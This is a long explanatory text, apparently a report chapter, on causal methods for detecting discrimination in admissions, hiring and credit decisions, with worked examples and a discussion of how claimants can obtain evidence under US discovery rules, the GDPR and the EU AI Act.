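In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Arcidiacono left the rating out of his preferred model because he believed that race influenced it. Card replied that the rating was an important factor in admissions and that excluding it was "not justified". If white applicants were stronger in the qualities it measured, omitting it would wrongly make the gap look like an effect of race.

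An analyst could not tell from Harvard's admissions records alone whether to control for the personal rating. Suppose 30% of white applicants and 20% of Asian American applicants get a high rating, and Harvard admits 10% of people with a high rating and 5% of everyone else. It then admits 6.5% of the white applicants and 6% of the Asian American applicants. The gap disappears when the analyst controls for the rating. That is correct if the ratings are accurate, but if admissions officers rated Asian American applicants lower because of bias, controlling for the rating hides the discrimination she is trying to measure.

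Card's model, which included the personal rating, found a very slight disadvantage for Asian American applicants that was not statistically significant. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022) later estimated from the trial data that typical Asian American applicants' admission rate would rise by 19%, or about one percentage point, if Harvard treated them as white. They disclose that Arcidiacono had been SFFA's expert witness and Kinsler its consultant, though SFFA did not fund the paper. Including the personal rating cut their estimate by less than half, so the rating accounts for only part of the disagreement. The experts also differed on other choices, such as whether to include recruited athletes and alumni's children.

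Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in *Findings of Fact and Conclusion of Law* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2019). She considered models with and without the personal rating, and accepted that Asian American applicants scored lower on it than their other recorded characteristics would predict. References from teachers and counsellors might explain part of this gap, and she could not rule out slight implicit bias among admissions officers, but she found no intentional discrimination. *AI and Holistic Review* (2019) notes that she still encouraged Harvard to train its officers about implicit bias and to use statistics "as a check on the process".

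An appeals court upheld the ruling, and a group of economists defended the use of Card's model before the Supreme Court in *Amicus Brief Economics Professors* (2022). The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 without deciding who was right about the personal rating. It held that Harvard's open consideration of race was unlawful, partly because Harvard's goals were too vague for a court to measure and because its policy counted race against some applicants. The Court cited a finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. That figure compares Harvard's policy with one that ignores race, so it does not show whether admissions officers marked Asian American applicants down relative to white ones.

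A college that no longer considers race can still use a personal rating or favour alumni's children. *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2023) examined 685,709 applications from Asian American and white students, and linked part of the gap between them to preferences for alumni's children, who are more often white. Whether an analyst should control for having a parent who attended the college depends on whether she thinks it is acceptable for colleges to favour those applicants.

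The choice of controls also matters in studies of preferences for other groups. In *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School*, Puelz (2026) analysed over 11,000 applications from before the 2023 ruling and concluded that the school had favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white and Asian ones with similar academic records. A critic could question one of his measures, a situational judgement test, on the same grounds as Harvard's personal rating.

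### Included-variable bias

The law professor Ian Ayres calls this problem included-variable bias. It arises when an analyst controls for a factor that the decision-maker had no good reason to use, and so hides the disparity the factor produces. Omitted-variable bias is the opposite error, leaving out a legitimate factor.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, cite Ayres's example of *Griggs*. An analyst who compared only Black and white workers with the same education would have found a smaller gap, but the case was about whether the company could require a diploma at all. Jung and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, give a simplified version. Let E be a worker's experience on a scale from 0 to 1, and let H = 1 if the worker has a diploma and 0 if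 not. The company promotes people with probability:

P(promotion) = E × H

Suppose 70% of a company's white workers and 30% of its Black workers have diplomas, and average experience is 0.5 in both groups. The company promotes 35% of the white workers and 15% of the Black workers. Comparing people with the same experience gives an average gap of 20 points, while comparing people with the same experience and education gives no gap. The second comparison shows that the company did not use race directly, but it does not reveal the disparate impact.

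Jung and colleagues propose a remedy called risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first uses all available information to estimate each person's chance of the outcome that matters, such as doing the job well. She then compares decisions across groups for people with the same estimated chance. Finally, she tests how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

For example, suppose 80% of applicants who pass a skills test would do a job well, compared with 40% of those who fail, and a diploma makes no difference. The employer rewards both:

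| | Hired with a diploma | Hired without one |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 90% | 50% |
| Failed the test | 50% | 10% |

Suppose also that 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants pass. Whatever their test result, 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have diplomas. The gap then depends on whom the analyst compares:

| Applicants compared | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Gap |
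|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 66% | 42% | 24 points |
| Same test result and same education | Equal rates | Equal rates | 0 |
| Those with an 80% chance of doing the job well | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| Those with a 40% chance | 42% | 26% | 16 points |

Eight points of the 24-point gap come from a useful test. The other 16 come from the diploma requirement, and controlling for diplomas hides them. If diplomas did predict performance slightly, risk adjustment would excuse only a correspondingly small part of the gap.

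Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for both minority groups as for white people. This ratio fell to 1.2 when the researchers controlled for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, but rose to about 2 when they compared people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. Some of the recorded reasons, such as "furtive movements", were correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. The disparity remained when they allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

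This method doesn't require anyone to treat race as a cause, but someone still has to choose the outcome that matters. Jung and colleagues assume that the only legitimate reason for a frisk is to find a weapon. A police chief might reply that frisks also deter crime in dangerous neighbourhoods. When Jung and colleagues controlled for location, the odds ratio for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6, while the ratio for Black pedestrians stayed at about 2. They warn that adding such controls can bring back included-variable bias.

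Risk adjustment would not have settled the Harvard case, because the two sides had no agreed measure of a successful admission. Nearly all Harvard students graduate, and the college also looked for qualities that no later record captures.

### Drawing political disagreements

Lam (2025), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes making disagreements about acceptable paths visible by drawing them. His basic graph is:

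protected attribute → merit → grades and test scores → decision

Two people can accept these arrows and still disagree. One may consider a rule that ignores race fair because they think differences in merit come mainly from people's own choices, while the other considers it "covert discrimination" because they think those differences come from unjust social conditions. Lam draws the same graph for both, but uses red to mark the bias that the second person sees. He pairs affirmative action with "reverse discrimination" in a similar way. He associates the view that merit is untainted with the political right and the opposite view with the left. He argues that the graphs give businesses and regulators "a common language".

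If both sides draw the same arrows in their graphs, they can stop arguing about whether race affects grades and argue about what an employer or college should do about it. But the colours only restate each side's answer to that question. The colours also combine two issues, because someone may think a disparity in schooling is unjust without thinking that every employer has to make up for it.

Lam's use of the word "effect" could cause further confusion. He gives a rule a total effect of zero if the viewer considers it fair, and a positive or negative effect if the viewer considers it discriminatory. For a data scientist, the size of the effect of race through grades doesn't depend on whether anyone considers it fair.

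Lam's other diagrams contain feedback loops and are more useful because research could test their claims. In one loop, past success brings a group more resources and so more success. In another, affirmative action makes a group dependent on preferences and diverts attention from improving its qualifications. Lam favours at most limited, temporary affirmative action, partly on this basis. However, he assumes the direction of these effects instead of estimating them. His main evidence is that Asian American households, which he says have not historically benefited from affirmative action, had a median income of $100,573 in 2021, compared with $48,297 for Black households. The two groups also differ in their histories of slavery, segregation and immigration, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of affirmative action.

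### When a causal rule leaves everyone worse off

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that some popular causal fairness rules can require admission by lottery, which Lam treats as an extreme position.

They imagine a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race influences educational opportunities, which influence both academic preparation and scores. The people with a stake in admissions all value graduation, and some also value diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with characteristics x is:

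u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × G

Here G = 1 if the applicant belongs to the under-represented group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the non-negative weight a person gives to diversity. Someone with λ = 0.25 would value an applicant from that group with a 60% chance of graduating as much as an applicant from outside it with an 85% chance.

Nilforoshan and colleagues show that for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, or one of several related rules, is worse for everyone who values both graduates and diversity, however they weigh the two, than some other policy with the same number of places. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college could have had more graduates and more diversity without the rule.

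The lottery result arises because counterfactual fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people she might have been if her race had been different. For the applicant with the highest chance, the two can be equal only if everyone included in the average has that same chance. If an applicant might have had any test score had her race been different, everyone in the other group must have this highest chance, and the same reasoning then applies to her own group. A college with places for 10% of its applicants would therefore have to give every applicant a 10% chance. In the paper's example, this happens even if the rule forbids only the direct path from opportunities to test scores, which might reflect expensive coaching, and allows the path through academic preparation.

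The lottery result does not hold if race changes everyone's score by the same amount. The earlier mortgage example is one such case, because being Latina lowers Nora's combined income and savings by exactly $14,000. The lender could satisfy counterfactual fairness with a threshold of $46,000 for Latino applicants and $60,000 for everyone else. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare in practice.

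The broader finding assumes that people judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity, and that they differ only in how much they value diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to reject an applicant because of an unfairly low score might prefer a counterfactually fair policy despite its results.

The best policies in Nilforoshan and colleagues' analysis set a separate threshold for each racial group. Title VII forbids such thresholds for employment tests, and the 2023 *SFFA* decision rules them out for college admissions. The researchers do not prove that a lawful policy would also be better for everyone.

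Lam describes the paper as an attempt to build causal fairness models that ran into limitations, but the paper was written to criticise such models. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) responds to the general problem more constructively. It measures how much predictive accuracy a decision-maker loses by removing each unfair path. A court could use these figures when deciding whether an employer needs a practice, but would still have to decide how much accuracy the employer must give up.

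Nilforoshan and colleagues would use causal reasoning to predict the consequences of each policy and choose the policy with the best results. That replaces the question of which paths are acceptable with how large λ, the weight given to diversity, should be. They acknowledge that people's preferences are hard to find out, and their method does not determine whose preferences should count when a college's staff, its applicants and the courts disagree.

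## How much do the findings depend on an uncertain causal graph?

The certificate example assumed that an applicant's group influences whether she holds a vocational certificate. On that graph, the total effect of belonging to group 1 was −0.16. Now suppose the arrow runs the other way:

group ← certificate → hiring

The group still influences hiring directly. The reversal makes no sense for race, which comes before any training course, but it could happen with religion if a church runs the courses and some trainees convert. The certificate is now a confounder, so the analyst must compare people with the same certificate status and average the results:

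TE = Σ P(W = w) × [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, W = w) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, W = w)]

If half of all applicants hold the certificate, this gives 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.10. The hiring records are the same as before, but six percentage points no longer count as an effect of group membership. The analyst would also get −0.10 if members of group 1 happened to live in regions with few training courses, which is more realistic for race.

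The change matters to a claimant who relies on the total effect, but much less to one who challenges the certificate requirement, because the employer's preference for certificates adds six points to the hiring gap on either graph.

### Why the data cannot choose

Suppose the two groups are the same size. On the original graph, half of the applicants belong to group 0 and 60% of those hold the certificate, so 30% of all applicants are in group 0 and hold the certificate. On the reversed graph, half of the applicants hold the certificate and 60% of those belong to group 0, which gives the same 30%. Every other combination matches too, so more records would not show which graph is correct. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) make the same point about rain and slippery pavements. A model in which slippery pavements cause rain can describe the statistics accurately,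 even though it is implausible.

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a graph from data by looking for patterns that only some graphs produce. These three graphs all produce the same pattern, in which A and C are unrelated among people with the same value of B:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. A collider, A → B ← C, produces a different pattern, because A and C are unrelated overall but usually become related among people with the same B. An algorithm can use this pattern to identify colliders and sometimes work out the direction of neighbouring arrows, but it often has to leave other links undirected. The number of possible graphs also grows very quickly with the number of variables, reaching about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten variables, as Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*.

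### Three sources of doubt

An analyst may draw an arrow in the wrong direction. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from two other problems, unmeasured confounders and disagreement about what the variables mean.

Work experience might be an unmeasured confounder if the employer considers it but the records omit it. If members of group 0 tend to have more experience, part of the ten-point gap between applicants with the same certificate status may be due to experience.

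The estimated direct effect can also depend on how the analyst defines the variables. Suppose the certificate comes in a basic and an advanced grade, and the employer hires 30% of people with the basic grade and 60% of people with the advanced one, whichever group they belong to. If two-thirds of group 0's certificate holders and one-third of group 1's have the advanced grade, the employer hires 50% of group 0's certificate holders and 40% of group 1's, as in the original table. An analyst who records only "certificate" or "no certificate" finds a direct effect of −0.10. One who records the grade finds −0.04, because the groups' hiring rates then differ only among people without a certificate.

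Each problem needs different evidence. The employer could start recording experience, and dates can often settle the direction of an arrow. Deciding what should count as a qualification takes knowledge of the job. None of this settles whether a causal path is acceptable, which is a dispute about values.

### Three graphs of the same incomes

Zanna and colleagues ran three causal discovery methods on the UCI Adult data, a widely used set of American census records, to see how each connected race, sex, age and marital status to earning more than $50,000 a year.

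The PC algorithm tests which variables become unrelated when others are held fixed, and it assumes there are no hidden confounders. It produced a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours.

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) instead scores whole graphs, rewarding good fit and penalising complexity. Its graph had far fewer arrows. It kept the direct arrow from sex to salary but had no directed path from race to salary.

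FCI, or Fast Causal Inference, works like PC but allows for hidden confounders, so it draws fewer definite arrows. Among the four attributes, it found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status, and it left the roles of race, sex and age unresolved.

An analyst who ran only GES might report that race does not affect income. Zanna and colleagues reject that inference, because the data contain nothing on inherited wealth, discrimination or unequal access to education. FCI found a link between sex and salary but did not settle its direction, so its result is compatible with an arrow either way, including PC's arrow from sex to salary.

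Zanna and colleagues say the exercise is an illustration. They did not estimate the size of any effect, and they do not claim that the three graphs are equally believable.

### Causal humility

Zanna and colleagues worry that an institution will give a causal explanation more weight than the evidence supports, especially once an analyst's qualifications have dropped out of the summary that managers read. They propose four requirements:

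- Analysts should disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
- Other people should be able to challenge the finding with a different plausible graph.
- "Unresolved" should be an acceptable result.
- The strength of a claim, and of any action based on it, should match the strength of the evidence. Where the possible harm is serious, weak evidence may still justify precautions.

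A short document called a Causal Card would accompany each finding. It would state the decision and the exact claim, the graphs the analyst considered, the important assumptions and omissions, and whether the claim holds under other plausible graphs. It would also label the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and record what the institution did about it. The card for the Adult data labels the claim "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and warns against asserting or denying a discriminatory path from any one graph.

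The label belongs to a claim and not to a whole graph, which is a sensible choice. In the certificate example, reversing the arrow affects some claims and leaves others alone:

| Claim about group 1 | Original graph | Reversed arrow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired less often than group 0 with the same certificate status | 10 points | 10 points | Stable |
| Disadvantaged by the employer's preference for certificates | 6 points | 6 points | Stable |
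| Less likely to be hired because group membership affects who gets a certificate | 6 points | 0 | Assumption-sensitive |

These labels consider only the direction of one arrow. A hidden factor such as experience could change them.

Zanna and colleagues have not tested the cards on auditors or managers, and offer no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include. The lack of such a rule is a serious gap, because a vendor could consider only graphs that agree with one another and label its finding stable, or add far-fetched ones until an unwelcome finding looks unresolved. Zanna and colleagues recognise this incentive but leave it to institutions to deal with.

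### How far do the numbers move?

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues found that the estimated total effect of race on recorded violent reoffending in the COMPAS data ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the causal graph. The graphs produced by the PC and FCI algorithms included a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while the one produced by GES did not. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed one indirect effect from 9.6 points against non-white defendants to 6.4 points in their favour.

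Some of this uncertainty is avoidable, because neither version of that arrow is believable. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard model allows an analyst to treat age and sex as merely associated with race, and doing so would come closest to the graph that gave 5.0 points.

A medical example is weaker evidence, although its estimated effect changes sign depending on the graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) used records of 299 heart failure patients to estimate how sex affects the risk of death. The direct effect was −6.88 percentage points using a graph drawn up with a medical expert and +3.17 using FCI's graph. But neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the standard deviation of the first was over 39 points, so the change of sign may mean very little.

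Their comparison of the graphs themselves is more informative. The expert's graph had 27 links, of which FCI found seven and the best of the four algorithms found ten. FCI's graph also turned every mediator except one, a measure of how well the heart pumps, into a confounder or something similar. The certificate example had the same problem with a single reversed arrow. The expert's graph is also an imperfect standard, because it relied on one person and contained loops, which these algorithms do not allow.

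Because the causal graph is uncertain, Valério and colleagues audit a program under many graphs. They resample the data, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and collect every graph that fits the analyst's restrictions, such as "sex comes before occupation". For each graph, they calculate how many people would get a different decision if their protected attribute changed.

They first tried this on 1,000 simulated people with a protected attribute and two other characteristics, X₁ and X₂. For one of the programs they audited, the share of rejected people who would have been accepted was:

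| Restriction | Average | 95% range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| The attribute comes before X₁ and X₂ | 57.9% | 50% to 67% |
| The attribute has no arrow to X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

Adding a time order made the evidence of discrimination much clearer. Forbidding one arrow in the graph made it almost disappear, and the range of results was again narrow. A narrow range therefore shows only that the permitted graphs give similar results, possibly because the analyst has ruled out the graphs that would give different ones.

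The approach also worked on real data with modest background knowledge. In the Adult data, the audit without restrictions pointed towards no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues specified that age, race, sex and native country come before all other variables, they found with high confidence that the programs disadvantaged women. They used only ten resamples, and their published counts of graphs are inconsistent, so the precision is doubtful. Still, the contrast suggests that ruling out impossible arrows could resolve some of the disagreement Zanna and colleagues found in the same data.

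Another option is to draw a less detailed graph. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, uses arrows between clusters of variables, which are much easier to estimate than arrows between individual variables. But a lawyer who wants to challenge one variable in a cluster learns less about that variable.

### Working out a bound

When the data cannot give a single answer, an analyst can calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest values compatible with the data. Sensitivity analysis measures how the result changes as an assumption gets further from the truth.

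Return to the ten-point gap between applicants with the same certificate status, and suppose again that the employer considers experience but did not record it. Let δ be the amount by which experience raises an applicant's chance of being hired, and let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of each group with experience. If δ is the same for everyone, and q₀ and q₁ do not depend on certificate status, then:

Gap after allowing for experience = −0.10 + δ × (q₀ − q₁)

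If both sides accept that experience adds at most 20 percentage points to anyone's chance, and that the groups differ in experience by at most 30 points in either direction, the adjustment can be no larger than 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The adjusted gap therefore lies between −0.16 and −0.04, so experience could explain more than half of the original gap but not all of it. To explain the whole gap, the employer would have to argue for something like a 25-point advantage from experience and a 40-point difference between the groups.

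An analyst can sometimes get a useful bound without assuming any limit on the strength of the hidden factor. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, imagine 100 patients, of whom 90 would die without treatment, and doctors who treat 50. At most ten of those treated did not need it, so the doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients in need, or 44% to 56%. If doctors treated 80 patients in a second group of 100 with the same risk, the range would be 78% to 89%. The ranges do not overlap, so patients in need were treated more often in the second group, whatever unrecorded information the doctors used.

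This method requires a reliable estimate of how many patients would die without treatment, which Byun and colleagues take from the period before a drug became available. They applied it to Paxlovid, a treatment for Covid-19, and limited how strong hidden factors could be in order to narrow the bounds. They found a racial gap in treatment, and hidden factors would have to be stronger than important recorded ones to explain it. Employers seldom have a comparable record of how the people they reject would have performed.

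Bounds for an uncertain graph can be much less decisive. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, calculated them for simulated data with 20 variables and 40 arrows, where they knew the right answer. They considered four types of people and estimated how much a change in the protected attribute would alter each type's predicted chance of an outcome:

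| Type of person | Calculated range, in percentage points | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | +17.3 to +44.6 | +18.6 |
| Second | −9.8 to +18.8 | −5.5 |
| Third | −2.3 to +23.2 | +21.1 |
| Fourth | −10.2 to +19.7 | +14.6 |

All four ranges contain the true effect, but three also contain zero. For the third type, the range would not prove that an effect exists, even though the true effect is 21 percentage points.

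Su and colleagues also used such bounds to build fairer programs. On the Adult data, their method cut measured unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043, while accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. The true graph for those data is unknown, so they measured fairness against one picked at random from the graphs that PC returned as possible. The result does not show how the program would perform if the true graph is not among those PC returned.

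### Ordinary metrics are fragile too

Zanna and colleagues cite Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, as evidence that causal findings are sensitive to hidden confounding. Most of that paper is in fact about ordinary fairness metrics and flawed data. It uses causal graphs to describe three common flaws:

- The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one, as when biased performance reviews stand for ability.
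- Some people are missing, such as the applicants a bank turned away.
- The firm's other policies affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers more interest and so makes them likelier to default.

Every realistic dataset they examined had at least one of these flaws, and about 60% had all three. They then tested programs on 14 standard datasets to see how far each metric could be from its true value. For one program trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult data, they allowed up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the true gap could reach the metric's maximum, because high-earning women are a small share of those records and a few errors concentrated among them can change their error rate completely.

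Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it does not use the outcome. This is somewhat reassuring for regulators who rely on impact ratios, although missing applicants can distort those too. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding more one at a time, so that readers can see which assumption the result depends on.

### Is a range any use to a court?

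A court must decide for one side, and how much an expert's range of estimates helps depends on where the range lies. If the gap after allowing for experience is between four and 16 points, the employer and the claimant can disagree about the graph and still agree that group 1 is at a disadvantage. The dispute is then about the size of that disadvantage, which may affect damages. If the range includes zero, as it does for the third type of person in Su and colleagues' simulation, the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

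A range of possible effects does not show how likely each effect is. If the range runs from ten points against a group to two points in its favour, discrimination against the group is not necessarily five times as likely as an effect in its favour. Similarly, a path that appears in 80% of the graphs an algorithm produces is not necessarily 80% likely to exist. A judge still needs other evidence about which graphs are believable.

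The other side can also try to widen the range by suggesting another hidden factor. A court could reasonably expect that side to say how strong the factor would have to be and to compare it with factors in the records, as Byun and colleagues do. If the strongest recorded factor changes an applicant's chances by 10 percentage points, an objection that needs a hidden factor to change them by 40 is weak.

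Defenders of causal graphs also reply that the regression evidence courts already hear rests on the same assumptions. An expert who regresses hiring on group membership alone finds a gap of 16 points, which falls to ten if she controls for the certificate. These are the total effects on the original and reversed graphs respectively, so by choosing her controls she has in effect chosen a graph, even if she never draws it. The experts in the Harvard case similarly disagreed about whether to control for the personal rating. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the usual margin of error on the ten-point figure would be about four points either way, but that margin covers only chance, not errors from unrecorded experience or a certificate with two grades.

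This reply is right about regression, but the causal graph is still uncertain. The reply also leaves out a practical problem. An opponent can attack each arrow in an expert's graph, while an expert who presents a regression table may never have to explain why she chose those controls. Unless the court asks both experts for the same disclosure, the one who shows her assumptions may seem less reliable.

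## Can claimants obtain the data, and would a court admit the analysis?

Experts can argue about a causal graph only once they have records to test it on, and in a discrimination case most of those records belong to the other side. Suppose a hiring program rejects a woman and she wants an expert to carry out a causal audit. The expert would need:

| Evidence | Purpose | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
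| Past decisions, including rejections | To measure the gap | The employer, often in the vendor's database |
| Applicants' race, sex and age | To compare groups | The employer, if it asked and applicants answered |
| Mediators and confounders, such as experience and type of job | To divide the gap into paths | The employer, although nobody may have recorded some of them |
| The program, or its output on test cases | To change an input and recalculate | The vendor |
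| Design records, such as the training data and the outcome the program predicts | To find where a disparity began | The vendor, or another company that built the underlying model |

The woman has her own application and a rejection email.

### Discovery in the United States

In American civil cases, each side can use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to demand documents and data from the other and question its witnesses under oath. The material must be relevant, and the demand must be proportionate to the needs of the case. A claimant can also subpoena a vendor, or sue it directly, as Derek Mobley did with Workday. A company can rarely withhold material entirely by claiming trade secrecy, because a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and how they use it.

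Reaching discovery is harder. A claimant has to allege facts that make her claim plausible before she sees the employer's records, or a federal court will usually dismiss the claim. The EEOC can demand records while it investigates a complaint, but it no longer investigates disparate impact.

Discovery is also limited to material that still exists. Federal rules require private employers to keep job applications for one year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A program may change several times in that period, so a claimant's lawyer should ask the employer early to preserve the version used to reject the claimant.

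### The right to an explanation in Europe

Most European countries have no equivalent of American discovery. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born software engineer without an interview. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that EU equality law did not entitle her to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a complete refusal to give information could be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination.

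Claimants can also seek information under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU decided who must provide that information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain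 the score, and the lender generally could not explain it.

In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte and colleagues criticise the ruling for ignoring how far humans relied on the score. This criticism is overstated, because the CJEU noted the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling still leaves open how much weaker that reliance could be before Article 22 stops applying. An employer that uses a score to rank applicants and then interviews half of them might fall outside Article 22.

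A second case concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the customer must be able to understand which of her data the assessment used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

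An explanation of how different data would have changed the result answers a but-for question about one input. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that she would have passed with a different postcode. That could reveal a suspicious practice, but not how many other women or members of her ethnic group it excluded. She would need other people's records to prove indirect discrimination, and the GDPR gives her access only to her own.

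### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision is not fully automated. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

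The right to an explanation under Article 86 will have little practical value before 2 December 2027. The Act began to apply generally in August 2026, but amendments in July postponed the requirements on Annex III systems to the later date, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The postponement does not mention Article 86, but the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained, when the change was still a proposal, that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody yet has a duty to provide an explanation under that article.

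The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. An applicant rejected in 2028 by a program that has been in use since 2026 without significant design changes may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Binkyte and colleagues consider both rights circular, because people must know that a system significantly affected them before they can ask for the information that would show how. They partly overstate the problem. Losing a job or a loan is plainly significant, and Article 86 requires only that the person considers the effect harmful. People do need to know that a program was involved, but the GDPR requires companies to disclose fully automated decisions, and the AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk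 system.

The circularity is more serious for discrimination. A rejected woman has little reason to suspect bias if she cannot see how the program treated men, and she has little chance of seeing that without bringing a claim. The consumer group BEUC similarly warns in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot detect discrimination without insight into how companies make decisions.

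The July amendments let national authorities that enforce anti-discrimination law request a system's documentation through the regulators that supervise the AI Act, who can demand it from the vendor or employer. An equality body could then compare groups without waiting for an applicant to work out what happened to her.

In 2025 the European Commission also announced that it was withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have created a stronger right. People seeking damages could have asked a court to order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system if they first showed that their claim was plausible. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise. The revised Product Liability Directive does contain a disclosure right, but it does not cover discrimination.

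The loss may be smaller than it appears. Binkyte and colleagues point out that the proposal focused on whether companies had followed the AI Act, for example by assessing risks and keeping documentation. It did not cover the source code or audit logs an expert might want. Still, a risk assessment might have shown that the vendor knew about a disparity, and the threat of a presumption would have given companies a reason to cooperate.

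### When nobody has recorded race

Even full access to an employer's files does not help if the files do not record protected attributes. US law bars many lenders from asking borrowers about race, except for mortgages and some other loans. European employers often avoid collecting data on ethnicity because the GDPR treats it as sensitive.

The amended AI Act makes it easier to use such data to test for bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a new Article 4a extends the permission in the old Article 10, which covered vendors of high-risk systems, to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems. Testing is optional, and a company that tests must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so a later claimant may be unable to check the company's work.

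When the records are missing, analysts can estimate race from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans live in a certain area. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white people, so someone with that surname in that area has a 1.2 in 1.8, or two-thirds, chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

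American regulators used this approach in a 2013 case about car loans from Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million. The method works better for measuring large groups than for classifying individuals, and its errors can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

Imagine 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. Three-quarters of the Black applicants live in the east of a city and three-quarters of the white applicants in the west. An expert who knows only their addresses could assign everyone in the east to the Black group and everyone in the west to the white group. Alternatively, she could count each eastern applicant as 75% Black and 25% white, and each western applicant the other way round. The table gives the gap in selection rates that she would find, in percentage points:

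| What the program does | True gap | Each person assigned to the likelier group | Each person counted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects 30% of white and 20% of Black applicants in both areas | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Selects 40% of applicants from the west and 20% from the east, whatever their race | 10 | 20 | 10 |

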